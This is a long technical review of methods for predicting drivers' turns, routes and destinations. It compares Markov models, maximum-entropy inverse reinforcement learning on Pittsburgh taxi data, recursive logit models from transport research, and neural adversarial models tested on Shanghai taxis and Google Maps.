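
With limited data, matching a longer history of road segments soon makes turn predictions less accurate. A table that matches only the last segment predicts 85.8% of turns correctly. Matching the last 100 segments lowers this to 79.3%, because few earlier trips share such a long history and the model guesses at random when it finds none. Falling back on shorter histories in those cases recovers most of the lost accuracy, and the best version, with five segments, reaches 86.2%.

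Accounting for the destination causes a worse problem for this kind of model. The researchers laid a grid over the map and matched trips that ended in the same cell. Accuracy is 85.8% when the whole map is one cell, so that the destination has no effect. It falls to 59.3% with a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, because hardly any earlier trips passed through the same junction on the way to the same cell.

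A model with learned costs avoids this problem.

| Predictor | Turns predicted correctly | Average log probability per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Best Markov model, by history | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Best Markov model, by destination | 85.8% | −0.319 |
| Maximum-entropy model, no context | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Maximum-entropy model, with context | 93.2% | −0.201 |

Adding context (the time of day, day of the week and traffic reports) reduces the share of turns predicted wrongly from 9.0% to 6.8%. The comparison adds all three at once, so it doesn't show how much the traffic reports improve predictions beyond the time and day.

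The comparison in the table can't separate the effect of the costs from that of the distribution either, because it doesn't include a version of the local rule. A follow-up paper, *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009), tests one on the same prediction task. With a separate cost for each road segment but no context, the local rule predicts 89.9% of turns correctly. So of the 4.8 percentage points between the best Markov model and the maximum-entropy model without context, 3.7 come from planning with learned costs and 1.1 from counting all the remaining paths instead of only the best one.

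The costs account for most of the improvement in predicting the most likely turn, but the sum over paths contributes more to the improvement in log probability, which reflects how well a model estimates the chance of each turn. The local rule scores −0.294, only 0.025 better than the Markov model, and the maximum-entropy model scores another 0.054 better than the local rule. This fits the results for whole routes.

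Given the destination, both models treat the next turn as depending only on the current road segment, not on how the driver got there. Real drivers are presumably reluctant to go back over roads they have just used, so Ratliff and colleagues added two facts about each possible turn to the local rule: whether the driver had already used that road on the trip, and whether it led to a junction the driver had already passed. The rule's accuracy rose from 89.9% to 91.9%, and its log probability from −0.294 to −0.226. Both figures are better than those of the maximum-entropy model, which sums over full paths but did not include this information.

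The maximum-entropy model could in principle have the same memory if each state recorded the last several segments instead of one, but the network would be much larger. The Pittsburgh map has 315,704 states when each is a single segment, about 2.5 million when each is a sequence of three, and over 23 million with sequences of five. The two added facts depend on the whole trip, so even five segments would often be too few to capture them.

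### Predicting the whole route

Markov models predict whole routes badly. Ziebart and colleagues tested them with five grid sizes for the destination. In every case, the most probable route shared about 62% of its distance with the real one, and the two routes shared at least 90% in about 30% of trips. On these two measures, the fastest path by road speed scored 72.5% and 44.0%, and the maximum-entropy model with context scored 82.6% and 61.0%.

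The Markov model gets 86% of turns right but does poorly on routes, mostly because errors compound over a trip. The test data contain roughly 30 decisions per trip, assuming that the turns and routes come from the same withheld trips. If errors were independent, a predictor that got 86% of turns right would get all 30 right on about 1% of trips, and one with 93% accuracy on about 12%. Both models match far more routes than that. Some wrong turns affect only a short distance, and the errors probably cluster on a minority of unusual trips.

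The score rose from 78.79% in the 22-feature study to 82.6% here. The test trips seem about equally hard, since the fastest path scores almost the same in both papers (72.38% and 72.5%). The later model used traffic data, trained on four times the share of trips and had a separate cost for every road segment. Any of these three changes could be responsible for the rise, because the researchers ran the route test only with the context included.

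The ten-point lead over the fastest path is also less informative than it looks, because the baseline estimates travel time coarsely, from the length and speed category of each segment. It leaves out congestion and the delays from turning left across traffic or waiting at lights. The maximum-entropy model can learn a penalty for each kind of turn and receives the traffic reports. Even a driver who only wanted to arrive as soon as possible would often avoid the baseline's "fastest" path, and the model's better prediction of that route would count as evidence that it had learned the driver's preferences.

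A better test would have estimated travel times for each road at each time of day, perhaps from the taxis' own GPS records, and then measured how much the model's learned weights improved predictions beyond those estimates. Ziebart and colleagues mention a project that used fleets of instrumented cars to estimate travel times in near real time, but didn't include such estimates in the comparison. They also left out the most useful baseline from the earlier paper, the best path under the local rule's weights.

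### Guessing where the taxi is going

Ziebart and colleagues first tested destination prediction on an easy task, using trips that ended at one of five places around the city. From the beginning of each trip, the model predicted which of the five the driver was heading for. The prior probability of each place came from the training trips.

In one example, a taxi's westward start makes the three eastern destinations very unlikely, and the model divides the remaining probability between the two western ones mainly according to how often drivers go to each. Accuracy over all the test trips is shown only in a graph, which covers up to 40% of the route and includes no competing method. Five places spread around a city are also much easier to tell apart than five on neighbouring streets.

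*Navigate Like a Cabbie* sets a harder problem, which is to predict where 1,881 withheld trips end without a complete list of possible destinations. Each predictor takes part of a trip as input and outputs one point on the map.

The maximum-entropy model's strongest competitor is Predestination, which Krumm and Horvitz (2006) developed using 7,335 trips by 169 drivers, nearly all from the Seattle area. Predestination divides the map into square cells and relies on the observation that people usually take fairly efficient routes. As a trip goes on, it lowers the probability that the destination is in a cell the driver is moving away from. In a later comparison, Ziebart and colleagues explain that Predestination uses travel time as a fixed measure of efficiency and learns how efficiently people drive by that measure, whereas the maximum-entropy model fixes how probability falls with cost and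 learns what the cost consists of.

This table shows the errors in kilometres, with "average" standing for the probability-weighted average position.

| Predictor | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, best grid at each point | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, 40 × 40 cells, likeliest | 7.98 | 7.74 | 6.10 | 5.42 | 4.59 | 4.24 |
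| Predestination, 40 × 40 cells, average | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Predestination, 80 × 80 cells, likeliest | 11.02 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.86 | 4.21 | 3.88 |
| Predestination, 80 × 80 cells, average | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum-entropy model, likeliest | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum-entropy model, average | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

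Early in the trip, the maximum-entropy model's error depends heavily on how it converts its probabilities into a single point. After 10% of the trip, predicting the most likely destination gives the largest error in the column, and predicting the average destination gives the smallest.

For example, suppose a taxi in the city centre could be heading for any of four places, each 10 km away, to the north, east, south and west. The northern place has a probability of 28% and the others 24% each. Guessing the northern place gives the best chance of being right, but a wrong guess is off by 14 or 20 km, and the expected error is 11.6 km. Guessing the average position, 0.4 km north of the centre, is never right, but the error is at most 10.4 km and the expected error is 10.0 km.

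Now suppose the taxi has driven far enough north to raise the probability of the northern place to 91%, with 3% for each of the others. Predicting the northern place gives an expected error of about 1.5 km. The average is 1.2 km short of that place because it includes the three unlikely ones, and predicting the average gives an expected error of about 2.5 km. The same thing happens in the real data. Averaging reduces the error by 4.48 km after 10% of the trip and by 0.74 km after 60%, makes no difference at 80%, and increases the error by 0.19 km at 90%.

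Averaging helps Predestination less than it helps Ziebart and colleagues' model. They suggest this is because their model is more sensitive to particular road segments, whereas Predestination works with whole cells. Predestination's results with two grid sizes support this explanation. After 10% of the trip, averaging reduces its error by 0.24 km with the larger cells and 2.33 km with the smaller ones. A finer grid leaves less probability in each cell, so there is less reason to predict only the most likely one.

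With averaging, the maximum-entropy model beats the best version of Predestination by 1.04 km at 10% and 1.45 km at 20%. The lead shrinks to 0.16 km at 40%, and at 60% Predestination is ahead by 0.24 km. They are level at 80%, and the maximum-entropy model leads again at 90%. One likely reason the lead shrinks is that the route so far eventually rules out most of the map under any sensible measure of efficiency. Near the start it rules out less, and a choice between two roads may be informative only if the model has learned which roads drivers prefer. The researchers attribute the early advantage to the learned costs, the use of road segments instead of cells, and the traffic and time-of-day data, but they didn't test these separately.

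The comparison also uses a modified version of Predestination. Krumm and Horvitz built a detailed prior from a government map of ground cover, since people rarely drive to places such as the middle of a lake, and from each driver's past destinations. They set aside some probability for new places, especially near familiar ones. Ziebart and colleagues replaced this with a simpler prior that depends only on where the trip began, and used the same prior in their own model. The comparison is therefore a fair test of two ways of interpreting a partial route. It is less informative about which complete system would work better in a private car, where knowing that the driver goes to the same office every morning helps a great deal.

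The table omits a much simpler predictor, which uses the taxi's current position as the guess for its destination. Dividing 100,000 miles by 13,000 trips gives an average of about 12 km per trip, and even if the discarded trips contributed no distance, the rest would average only about 18 km. If the percentages refer to distance, a taxi that has completed 90% of its trip is on average less than 2 km from its destination. Guessing its current position would therefore beat every method in the table at that point, where the lowest error is 3.13 km. This guess would be poor early in the trip, but it shows that the late errors are large given the information available to the predictors. That information did not include how close the trip was to ending, so the predictors presumably still assigned substantial probability to places further along the road.

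### Other drivers and other cities

The training and test trips came from the same city, and the researchers split the data by trip, not by driver or district. The results therefore show that the model can predict new trips by the same group of drivers on the same roads. Ziebart and colleagues say that the approach can generalise to road networks outside the training data, but neither paper tests this. The larger model's separate segment costs couldn't transfer to another network, because each one applies to a particular street in Pittsburgh.

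Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers to choose less efficient routes than taxi drivers and to visit fewer places, which would make their routes harder to predict but their destinations easier. A taxi's GPS record also doesn't show whether the driver or the passenger chose the route.

*Improving Hybrid Vehicle Fuel Efficiency Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vogel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2012) applied a method close to the Pittsburgh one to private cars. It fitted a separate model for each of 12 drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the destination unknown. On average the models predicted 65% of turns correctly, against 39% for random guessing, and predicted all of the next five turns correctly 27% of the time, against 2%. These figures are hardly comparable with the 93.2% for the taxis. Vogel and colleagues point out that knowing the destination and pooling all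 the drivers' data make turns much easier to predict. Their drivers often returned to the same places, averaging 31 different destinations over 145 trips, but about 39% of the destinations in the test data had not appeared in training.

Both Pittsburgh papers fit one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so their models can't represent differences in preference between drivers. Ziebart and colleagues had evidence that such differences are common, from a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city. One of the survey's four maps showed seven routes between two familiar places, and students said which they would take in each of six situations, such as the evening rush hour or just after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation. Fifteen of the students changed their choice with the situation. A model with time-of-day features can partly account for those changes, but not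 for differences between students in the same situation. Students disagreed more on this map than on the other three, and they were only saying what they would do, so the figures probably overstate how much taxi drivers differ on an average trip.

The researchers note that the method can fit separate weights for each driver, but they report no results for this. It is therefore unknown how many of the 39% of routes that the larger model failed to match were the usual choice of a driver with different preferences. Pan, Li and colleagues, who studied where and when taxi drivers choose to work, assume that each driver has unique preferences that change with experience. Among the 12 Bay Area drivers, turn accuracy ranged from 81% for the most predictable driver to 32% for the least predictable, whose turns a random guess would have got right 25% of the time.

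## Overlapping routes and the recursive logit models of transport research

The Pittsburgh models describe a driver's unexplained choices as a probability distribution over whole routes. Transport researchers derived the same distribution from *random utility*. In a random-utility model, every traveller takes the best option, but the analyst cannot see everything that makes an option good and so can only calculate the probability of each choice.

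### From random utility to path probabilities

Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, applied this idea to one road link at a time, in a model known as the *recursive logit*. On reaching a junction, the traveller gives each outgoing link a score with three parts: minus the link's cost, a random shock, and the expected value of the rest of the journey. The traveller can see the shocks on the links immediately ahead, such as a lorry blocking one of them, but learns about later shocks only on arriving at later junctions. The value of being on link k is the expected score of the best outgoing link a:

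V(k) = E[ max ( −c(a) + μ ε(a) + V(a) ) ],

where c is cost, ε is the shock and μ is the noise scale. If the shocks are independent draws from the type I extreme-value distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero, this becomes

V(k) = μ log Σ exp( (−c(a) + V(a)) / μ ).

This *log-sum* equals the soft value of the maximum-entropy model, and both models give each move the same probability. The derivation also shows that the soft value includes the benefit of having a choice. Two links that are each worth −5 before the shocks have a log-sum of −4.31 at noise scale 1. The difference of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, is the benefit of being able to take whichever link turns out better on the day.

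Taking exponentials turns the log-sums into linear equations, like those for the four-node network with a loop. Zimmermann and Frejinger report that a later reformulation lets analysts solve one linear system for all destinations at once. They trace the idea of avoiding path lists to Dial's 1971 method for distributing traffic over a network. The random-utility side has a separate history. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) classifies the model as a special case of dynamic discrete choice, a family of models economists have used for problems such as when to replace a bus engine.

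The recursive logit and the maximum-entropy model agree exactly under the following conditions:

- The shocks are independent and extreme-value distributed, with the same scale at every junction.
- Each move has a certain outcome, and travellers do not discount later costs.
- Both models add up the same costs over links and allow the same paths, including any with loops.
- The sum over those paths is finite.

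According to Zimmermann and Frejinger, the remaining difference between the 2008 taxi model and the recursive logit is how the values are computed. Ziebart and colleagues approximated them, whereas Fosgerau and colleagues solved for them exactly.

### When two routes are nearly one

Suppose 900 drivers can reach the same factory by a valley road or a hill road, both 10 km long and equal in cost. The model sends 450 along each. The council then opens a second slip road at the end of the hill road, so that drivers have two equally good ways to cover the last 100 m. There are now three routes of equal cost, and the model assigns a third of the drivers to each. It therefore predicts 600 drivers on the hill road, although the new slip road saves no time. With four slip roads, it would predict 720.

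The jump comes from the log-sum. The model assumes that shocks are as large at the slip roads as at the main fork, so a choice between two nearly identical 100 m stretches adds 0.69 units of utility, as much as a choice between two different ways across town. If each kilometre lowers utility by 1 unit, opening the slip road makes the hill road more attractive by the same amount as shortening it by 690 m.

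The model makes a similar error when predicting the effect of a closure. If one slip road closes, the model raises the probabilities of the other two routes by the same proportion, so 150 of the 300 drivers who used it switch to the valley road. Nearly all of the 300 would presumably use the other slip road. The error arises because the ratio between two routes' probabilities depends only on the costs of those two routes, a property economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

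Ziebart and colleagues used this layout to show label bias in the local rule, and treated a probability of one third for each route as correct. That is reasonable if the two hill routes share their first kilometre and then run through different districts, because drivers have three distinct options. It is a poor prediction if the two hill routes share 9.9 km out of 10. The maximum-entropy formula gives one third in both cases because it does not depend on the length of shared road.

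The local rule doesn't solve the problem either, because it no longer gives an even split on the drive home, when all three routes separate at the factory gate.

### Path size and link size

In models where drivers choose from a list of complete routes, a common correction is *path size*, which Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire proposed in 1999. To calculate it, modelers divide the length of each stretch of a route by the number of listed routes that use it, add up the results, and divide the total by the route's length. The valley road has a path size of 1. Each hill route shares 9.9 km with one other route, so its path size is 0.99/2 + 0.01 = 0.505. The simplest version of the model multiplies each route's exponential by its path size, which gives the hill road 50.2% of drivers. If the hill routes shared only 1 km, their path sizes would be 0.95 and the hill road would get 65.5%.

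The result depends on which routes are on the list. *Path Size Logit route choice models* points out that real networks contain many very long routes that an analyst should regard as unrealistic. Hardly anyone would take a 60 km route that follows the hill road for 9.9 km and then leaves it, but adding it to the list lowers the path size of each sensible hill route to 0.34 and the hill road's share to about 40%. The paper proposes an adaptive form of path size to deal with such problems.

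The distance two routes share may also not reflect how alike they seem to a driver. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006), in *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks*, define the correlation between routes using a simplified network of only the easily identified roads that matter to drivers.

A recursive model has no list of routes to count, and any correction for overlap must be a sum over links. Fosgerau and colleagues therefore propose *link size*, a feature based on the share of drivers expected on each link. The analyst computes these shares once, using provisional cost weights, and adds the feature to the model. A positive cost weight on this feature makes heavily shared links less attractive.

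In the factory example, if each stretch is a single link, the shared part of the hill road has a link size of 2/3, and the valley road and slip roads have 1/3 each. The link sizes along a hill route add up to 1, against 1/3 for the valley road, so splitting traffic evenly between the hill and valley roads requires a penalty weight of about 1.04 on link size. With three slip roads instead of two, the weight would have to be about 1.46. The model uses one weight for all the different layouts in a city, so link size can correct for overlap only approximately.

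### Letting the noise scale vary

In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) point out that path size and link size do not solve the closure problem unless the analyst recalculates them whenever the network changes. Their *nested recursive logit* model lets the noise scale differ from link to link.

If the scale is μₛ at the slip roads and 1 elsewhere, the choice between the slip roads is worth μₛ log 2. The hill road's share falls from 67% when μₛ is 1 to 59% at 0.5 and 52% at 0.1, and it approaches one half as μₛ approaches zero. The predicted effects of closures also look more sensible. At a scale of 0.1, each slip road carries about 233 of the 900 drivers, and closing one sends only about 16 drivers to the valley road.

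Mai and colleagues show the same effect in a network where two links leave the origin and each leads to three routes. When the scales after the two links are 0.5 and 0.8, removing the most popular route raises the probabilities of the two routes that share its first link by 151% and those of the three routes through the other link by 93%. In the plain model, all five would rise by about 81%.

This correction applies where routes share a stretch and then separate. It doesn't change the prediction for the drive home, because the three roads leave the factory from a single junction and there are no further choices. The nested formula still gives each road a third, whatever the scales. *A method of integrating correlation structures for a generalized recursive route choice* (Mai, 2016) allows a richer family of choice models at each junction, which could handle this case by giving the two slip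 roads correlated shocks.

Unequal scales make the model much slower to fit, because the values no longer cancel along a path and the equations are no longer linear. Mai and colleagues solve the equations by repeated updating, which takes about 100 rounds for high precision from the plain model's solution and about 200 from a uniform starting point. They also double the speed of estimation by accepting rough solutions until the search is close to the best weights. Zimmermann and Frejinger list an estimation time of 30 hours for this study. For a cycling study on a network of 42,384 links, they list one hour for the plain recursive logit and 336 hours for the nested one.

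### Does the correction predict better?

Mai and colleagues compared the models on GPS records of car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, the same data that Fosgerau and colleagues used. The network has 3,077 nodes and 7,459 links and is uncongested, so the researchers could treat travel times as fixed. The sample contains 1,832 trips of at least five links, to 466 destinations, with more than 37,000 link choices in total.

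All four models have penalties for travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links, and two of them also include link size. Since 7,459 separate noise scales are too many to estimate, the nested models calculate each link's scale from its travel time, its link size and the number of links leading out of it. To test prediction, the researchers fitted the models to a random 80% of the trips, scored them on the other 20%, and repeated this 40 times.

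| Model | Weights to fit | Log probability of all trips, fitted | Average per trip, fitted | Average per trip, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | −6,303.9 | −3.441 | −3.392 |
| Nested | 7 | −6,187.9 | −3.378 | −3.336 |
| Plain with link size | 5 | −6,045.6 | −3.300 | −3.252 |
| Nested with link size | 8 | −5,952.0 | −3.249 | −3.204 |

In cross-validation, the gain from nesting is only slightly smaller on held-out trips than in the fitted data. It falls from 0.063 to 0.056 per trip without link size as a feature, and from 0.051 to 0.048 with it.

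The gain is modest, however. On held-out trips, nesting raises the geometric mean probability of the observed routes by about 6%, while adding link size to the plain model raises it by 15% with a single extra weight. Doing both raises it by 21%. Mai and colleagues cite earlier studies that also got the best fit and predictions by combining an explicit overlap feature with correlated shocks. Some of the nested model's advantage may come from link size, which helps set its noise scales. The researchers warn that the two uses of link size rely on the same variation in the data, although they found no sign that this made the weights impossible to separate here.

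All four models score about 0.05 better on held-out trips than on the data used to fit them, whereas overfitting would make them score worse. The 40 random draws probably happened to contain slightly easier trips. Every model was tested on the same draws, so this should hardly affect the differences between them.

The experiment doesn't test how well the models predict where drivers go when a route closes or a new one opens, which is the prediction nesting was designed to improve. Mai and colleagues also don't report separate scores for trips with heavily overlapping alternatives, where the gain should be largest. They compare recursive models only with one another. Zhao and Liang later tested the recursive logit against other kinds of predictor on Shanghai taxi trips.

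### Choosing flows instead of routes

*Perturbed utility route choice*, introduced in 2022, is another way to deal with overlap. It models the share of drivers on each link directly. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the model finds the flows that maximize total utility minus a penalty, while requiring that as many drivers leave each intermediate junction as enter it. Because the penalty is convex, it discourages solutions that put everyone on a single best route. The penalty represents variety in drivers' choices rather than congestion.

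Suppose the penalty on each link is a tenth of its length in kilometres times the square of its flow, where flow is the share of all drivers who use the link. Let h be the share on the hill road, split equally between the two slip roads. The valley road's penalty is (1 − h)². The shared part of the hill road adds 0.99h², and the two slip roads together add 0.005h². The total is smallest when h is 50.1%. The model needs no overlap feature because it counts the shared 9.9 km once, however many slip roads there are.

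This model can also predict that nobody uses a road. With the same penalty and only one slip road, the valley road gets no drivers once it costs 2 units more than the hill road. A logit model with a noise scale of 1 would still predict that 12% of drivers use it. Leaving unattractive links empty is more realistic than spreading a few drivers over every road in the city, but it makes it difficult to fit the model to individual trips. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) explains that the likelihood is zero if an observed route uses a link with no predicted flow. Shortest-path predictors have the same problem when they are scored by log probability. With aggregate data, analysts can avoid the problem and estimate the weights by linear regression.

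Link flows also do not fully determine which routes drivers took. If half the drivers turn left at one fork and half turn left at the next, the flows do not show whether the same drivers turned left both times. An analyst needs a further assumption to calculate the probability of a complete route.

### What a list of routes does to the estimates

Most route choice models in transport research are *path-based*. The analyst first generates a *choice set*, a list of plausible routes for each trip, and then estimates how travellers choose among them. The analyst usually doesn't know which routes the travellers actually considered.

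Zimmermann and Frejinger show how much the list of candidate routes can matter, using simulated trips on a small network with 15 possible routes. The true penalty for travel time was 2.00 per unit. They fitted path-based models with lists of different lengths, and if a trip's list lacked the route taken, they added it.

| Model | Share of trips on listed routes, under the true costs | Estimated cost of travel time |
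|---|---|---|
| Path-based, 5 routes | 66% | −3.35 |
| Path-based, 8 routes | 88% | −2.00 |
| Path-based, 12 routes | 99.7% | 2.06 |
| Path-based, all 15 routes | 100% | 2.15 |
| Recursive logit | 100% | 2.15 |

With the two shortest lists, the estimates have the wrong sign, implying that travellers prefer longer travel times. This happens because a slower route that isn't on the list enters the data only for the trips on which someone took it, so it appears to be chosen every time it is available. The fitting procedure could not fit this pattern with the features and failed to converge. The eight-route list produced this error even though it covered 88% of trips.

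Listing too many routes caused less error than listing too few. In a second simulation, travellers considered only 12 of the 15 routes, and the recursive logit, which allows all 15, estimated the cost at 2.04. This was an easy test, because the three ignored routes were so slow that they would have attracted only about 0.3% of trips. If travellers were unaware of an attractive route, a model that includes it could be badly wrong about what they value.

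The list of routes given to a path-based model affects its predictions even when the costs are known. Zimmermann and Frejinger gave each model the true costs and 100 trips to distribute. On one link into the destination, the path-based models predicted 61 trips with the five-route list and 46 with either the eight- or the twelve-route list. The recursive logit predicted 49.

They also compared *accessibility*, the expected utility of the best available route, which planners use to judge road improvements. It ranged from −0.96 with the shortest list to −0.55 with all routes. An analyst who generates new lists after a road improvement can therefore find that accessibility has fallen, which transport researchers call the Valencia paradox.

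Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva proposed a partial remedy in 2009. They treat the list as a sample from all possible routes and correct the likelihood for each route's chance of being sampled. This gives consistent estimates of the weights, but Zimmermann and Frejinger say it is still unclear how to make predictions from the corrected model.

In defense of choice sets, Bekhor and Toledo object that link-based models can predict paths with loops, which they consider unrealistic, and Bliemer and Taale argue that generating choice sets saves computation on large networks. Zimmermann and Frejinger answer that paths with loops usually have tiny probabilities and that analysts can discard them when simulating trips.

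The computational objection is still partly valid. According to *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data*, the recursive logit is hard to apply to big networks because it involves large matrices. Standard estimation solves for the values again at every trial set of weights. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* instead proposes finding the values and the weights together by solving a single optimisation problem with the log-sum equations as constraints.

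Link-based models avoid listing routes by making a Markov assumption. Like the Pittsburgh models, they ignore how the traveller reached the current state, which is usually just the current link. Tran and colleagues note that memory, habitual plans and features of the route as a whole can all violate this assumption. In the Pittsburgh data, for example, Ratliff and colleagues predicted turns better once they took account of the roads a driver had already used.

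A toll that drivers pay only once a day, however many toll roads they use, raises the same difficulty. A path-based model adds the toll to every listed route that includes a toll road, but a recursive model has to record in each state whether the driver has already paid. This doubles the number of states, and every further yes-or-no fact about the trip so far can double it again.

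## Larger road datasets and neural cost functions

The Pittsburgh models and the recursive logit both calculate the cost of a road by adding up weighted features, and the weights stay the same wherever the driver is going. A neural network can replace this weighted sum, so that the cost of a left turn might depend on the type of road or the distance still to drive. The published comparisons make it hard to tell how much this flexibility improves predictions, because the neural models usually differ from the simpler ones in other ways too.

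### Learning costs by telling real trips from generated ones

If the cost of a link depends on the destination, the driver and the weather, an analyst has to solve for the soft values again for every combination, at every step of the fitting. Zhao and Liang avoid this by using *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, a method from robotics that trains two networks against each other. The *generator* produces trips by choosing a turn at each junction. The *discriminator* looks at moves from real and generated trips and estimates the probability that each one is real. This estimate has a fixed form:

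D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the generator's probability of making the move and f is a score that the discriminator learns. The generator receives a reward of f − log π for each move and changes its behaviour to earn more.

Suppose real drivers turn left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, while the generator turns each way half the time. If real and generated trips reach the junction equally often, the optimal discriminator has exp(f) equal to 0.8 for a left turn and 0.2 for a right turn. The generator's reward is then log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for turning left and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for turning right, so it learns to turn left more often. Once it turns left 80% of the time, both rewards are zero and training no longer changes its turn probabilities.

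At that point, f is the logarithm of the real drivers' probability of making the move. In a maximum-entropy model, this equals minus the cost of the move plus the change in soft value. The discriminator therefore has one part that estimates the cost and another that estimates the soft values, which avoids computing the partition function.

Zhao and Liang compare this method with two that predict moves without estimating costs. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to predict each recorded move independently of the rest of the trip. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* also uses a generator and a discriminator, but its discriminator has no separate part for costs.

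### The Shanghai comparison

The data come from 10,609 Shanghai taxis over six days in April 2015. The study area has 318 junctions and 712 links that average 200 metres, so it is much smaller than the Pittsburgh map. The data show when each taxi had a passenger, so the researchers could keep only occupied trips and did not have to guess where each one ended. After filtering, they had 24,470 trips, which they split into five parts for cross-validation. They trained each model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trips to see how much data it needed.

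All three neural methods predicted routes better than recursive logit, path size logit and a version of path size logit with neural costs. Zhao and Liang report p-values below 0.001 for these differences. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored best on every measure, though its lead over the other adversarial method was small.

With 10,000 training trips, it had an *edit distance* of 0.228. This is the number of link insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the number of links in the real route. On a 20-link route, that is four or five changes.

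Neural costs made little difference to path size logit when both versions used the same features and chose from the same five shortest routes. Zhao and Liang suggest that the short list of routes limited the neural version. The recursive logit did slightly worse than path size logit on measures of route similarity, especially with little training data, but it gave reasonably good log probabilities.

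The researchers dropped trips of fewer than 15 links, or about 3 km, because around 80% of them followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. Dropping these trips makes the test more sensitive, but also makes the neural models' advantage larger than it would be on all taxi trips. If half of all trips were short and the models tied on those, a lead of ten percentage points on the long trips would be a lead of five overall. The comparison also doesn't include the shortest path as a baseline, which would have been strong on the short trips and informative on the long ones.

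When several test trips had the same origin and destination, Zhao and Liang compared each predicted route with all of them and kept the best score. If nine drivers take the main road and one takes a back street, a model that always predicts the back street gets a perfect edit distance, as does a model that predicts the correct 90–10 split.

This scoring rule favours models that concentrate on a few well-used routes. The recursive logit gives some probability to every route, so some of its simulated trips follow routes that nobody took, which lowers its score. This may partly explain why it did worse than path size logit, which only predicts one of five short routes. Log probability doesn't have this problem, since it depends on the probability the model gave each recorded trip. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning scored best on that measure too.

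The inputs also differed. At each link, the neural models receive the length of the shortest path to the destination, the number of links and turns along it, and how many links of each road type it contains. The recursive logit receives only the length, road type and turn direction of individual links. It can account for what lies ahead by adding up costs over the remaining routes, but the cost it assigns to a link can't depend on how far away the destination is.

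The comparison therefore mixes the effect of neural costs with the effect of letting costs depend on the destination. Tran and colleagues warn against this and say comparisons should control the information each model receives. One could also give the recursive logit the shortest-path features. Its equations would still be linear, but the analyst would have to solve a separate set for each destination.

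Removing these features from the adversarial model raised its edit distance from 0.228 to 0.829, because many of its generated trips looped and never reached the destination. The generator learns by trial and error, and without the features it has little to guide it there. The training method therefore depends on the features, but this result doesn't show how much they contribute to the model's lead over the recursive logit, which doesn't need them to reach the destination.

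The neural model also takes much longer to fit. With 10,000 trips, preparing the features and training the model took about six hours, compared with four minutes for the recursive logit. Once trained, it generated routes for the test set faster, in 1.5 seconds compared with 4.1 seconds.

Zhao and Liang also used the Shanghai data to test whether individual drivers have different preferences, a question the Pittsburgh researchers had left open. They took the 50 drivers with the most trips and had the model learn a set of numbers describing each one. The average log probability of held-out trips rose from −4.206 to −3.869, which means the geometric mean probability of the routes drivers took increased by about 40%. Edit distance fell from 0.245 to 0.223. Drivers seem to differ, but for this group the shared costs already accounted for most of what the model could predict.

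### Destinations missing from the training data

In Zhao and Liang's test on unseen destinations, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning again did best. It already outperformed path size logit and the recursive logit with 100 training trips, and its lead grew with 1,000. Increasing the number to 10,000 made little further difference.

With 100 or 1,000 trips, behaviour cloning was much worse than the other models, but it nearly matched the adversarial model with 10,000. Estimating costs therefore seems most useful when data are scarce. With enough trips, a network that copies recorded turns can also handle new destinations if its inputs describe them in general terms.

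Those inputs make this test easier than it sounds. The networks are given the distance to the destination and the kind of roads that lead there, but not which link it is. A new destination 2 km away therefore produces inputs much like those for a familiar one 2 km away. The recorded trips end on 664 of the 712 links, so most unseen destinations probably had neighbours in the training data, and the paper doesn't mention excluding those neighbours.

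The removed-link illustration uses a single origin and destination, with 59 recorded trips over 12 routes, and had no real detours for comparison. The adversarial model's inputs include the shortest path on the altered map, so they already describe a sensible detour.

### What Google's improvement measures

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* fits costs to a road network with about 200 million states. The trips come from people using the app's navigation over two weeks, and the training and test trips are from different dates. Training uses 110 million routes and validation uses 10 million. The average car trip is 9.7 km long and covers about 100 road segments. The map is too large to handle at once, so the researchers divide it into regions and fit a separate model to each.

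They use two baselines that are not learned from trips. One is the fastest route according to predicted travel times. The other adds hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

The reported 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is the relative increase in the share of trips the model predicts exactly, compared with the baseline that includes penalties. For cars worldwide, this share rises from 42.8% to 49.6%, or 6.8 percentage points (about 16%). For two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, it rises from 44.8% to 55.6%, or 10.9 points (about 24%). The two-wheeler result covers nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available.

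Under the exact-match criterion, a prediction with one wrong segment in a hundred counts as a failure. The researchers also report an *overlap score*, the number of segments that the predicted and actual routes share divided by the number that appear in either. If two ten-segment routes share eight segments, the score is 8/12, or 67%. For cars worldwide, the learned costs raise the average overlap from 69.1% to 72.1%, so many of the routes that became exact matches were probably close already.

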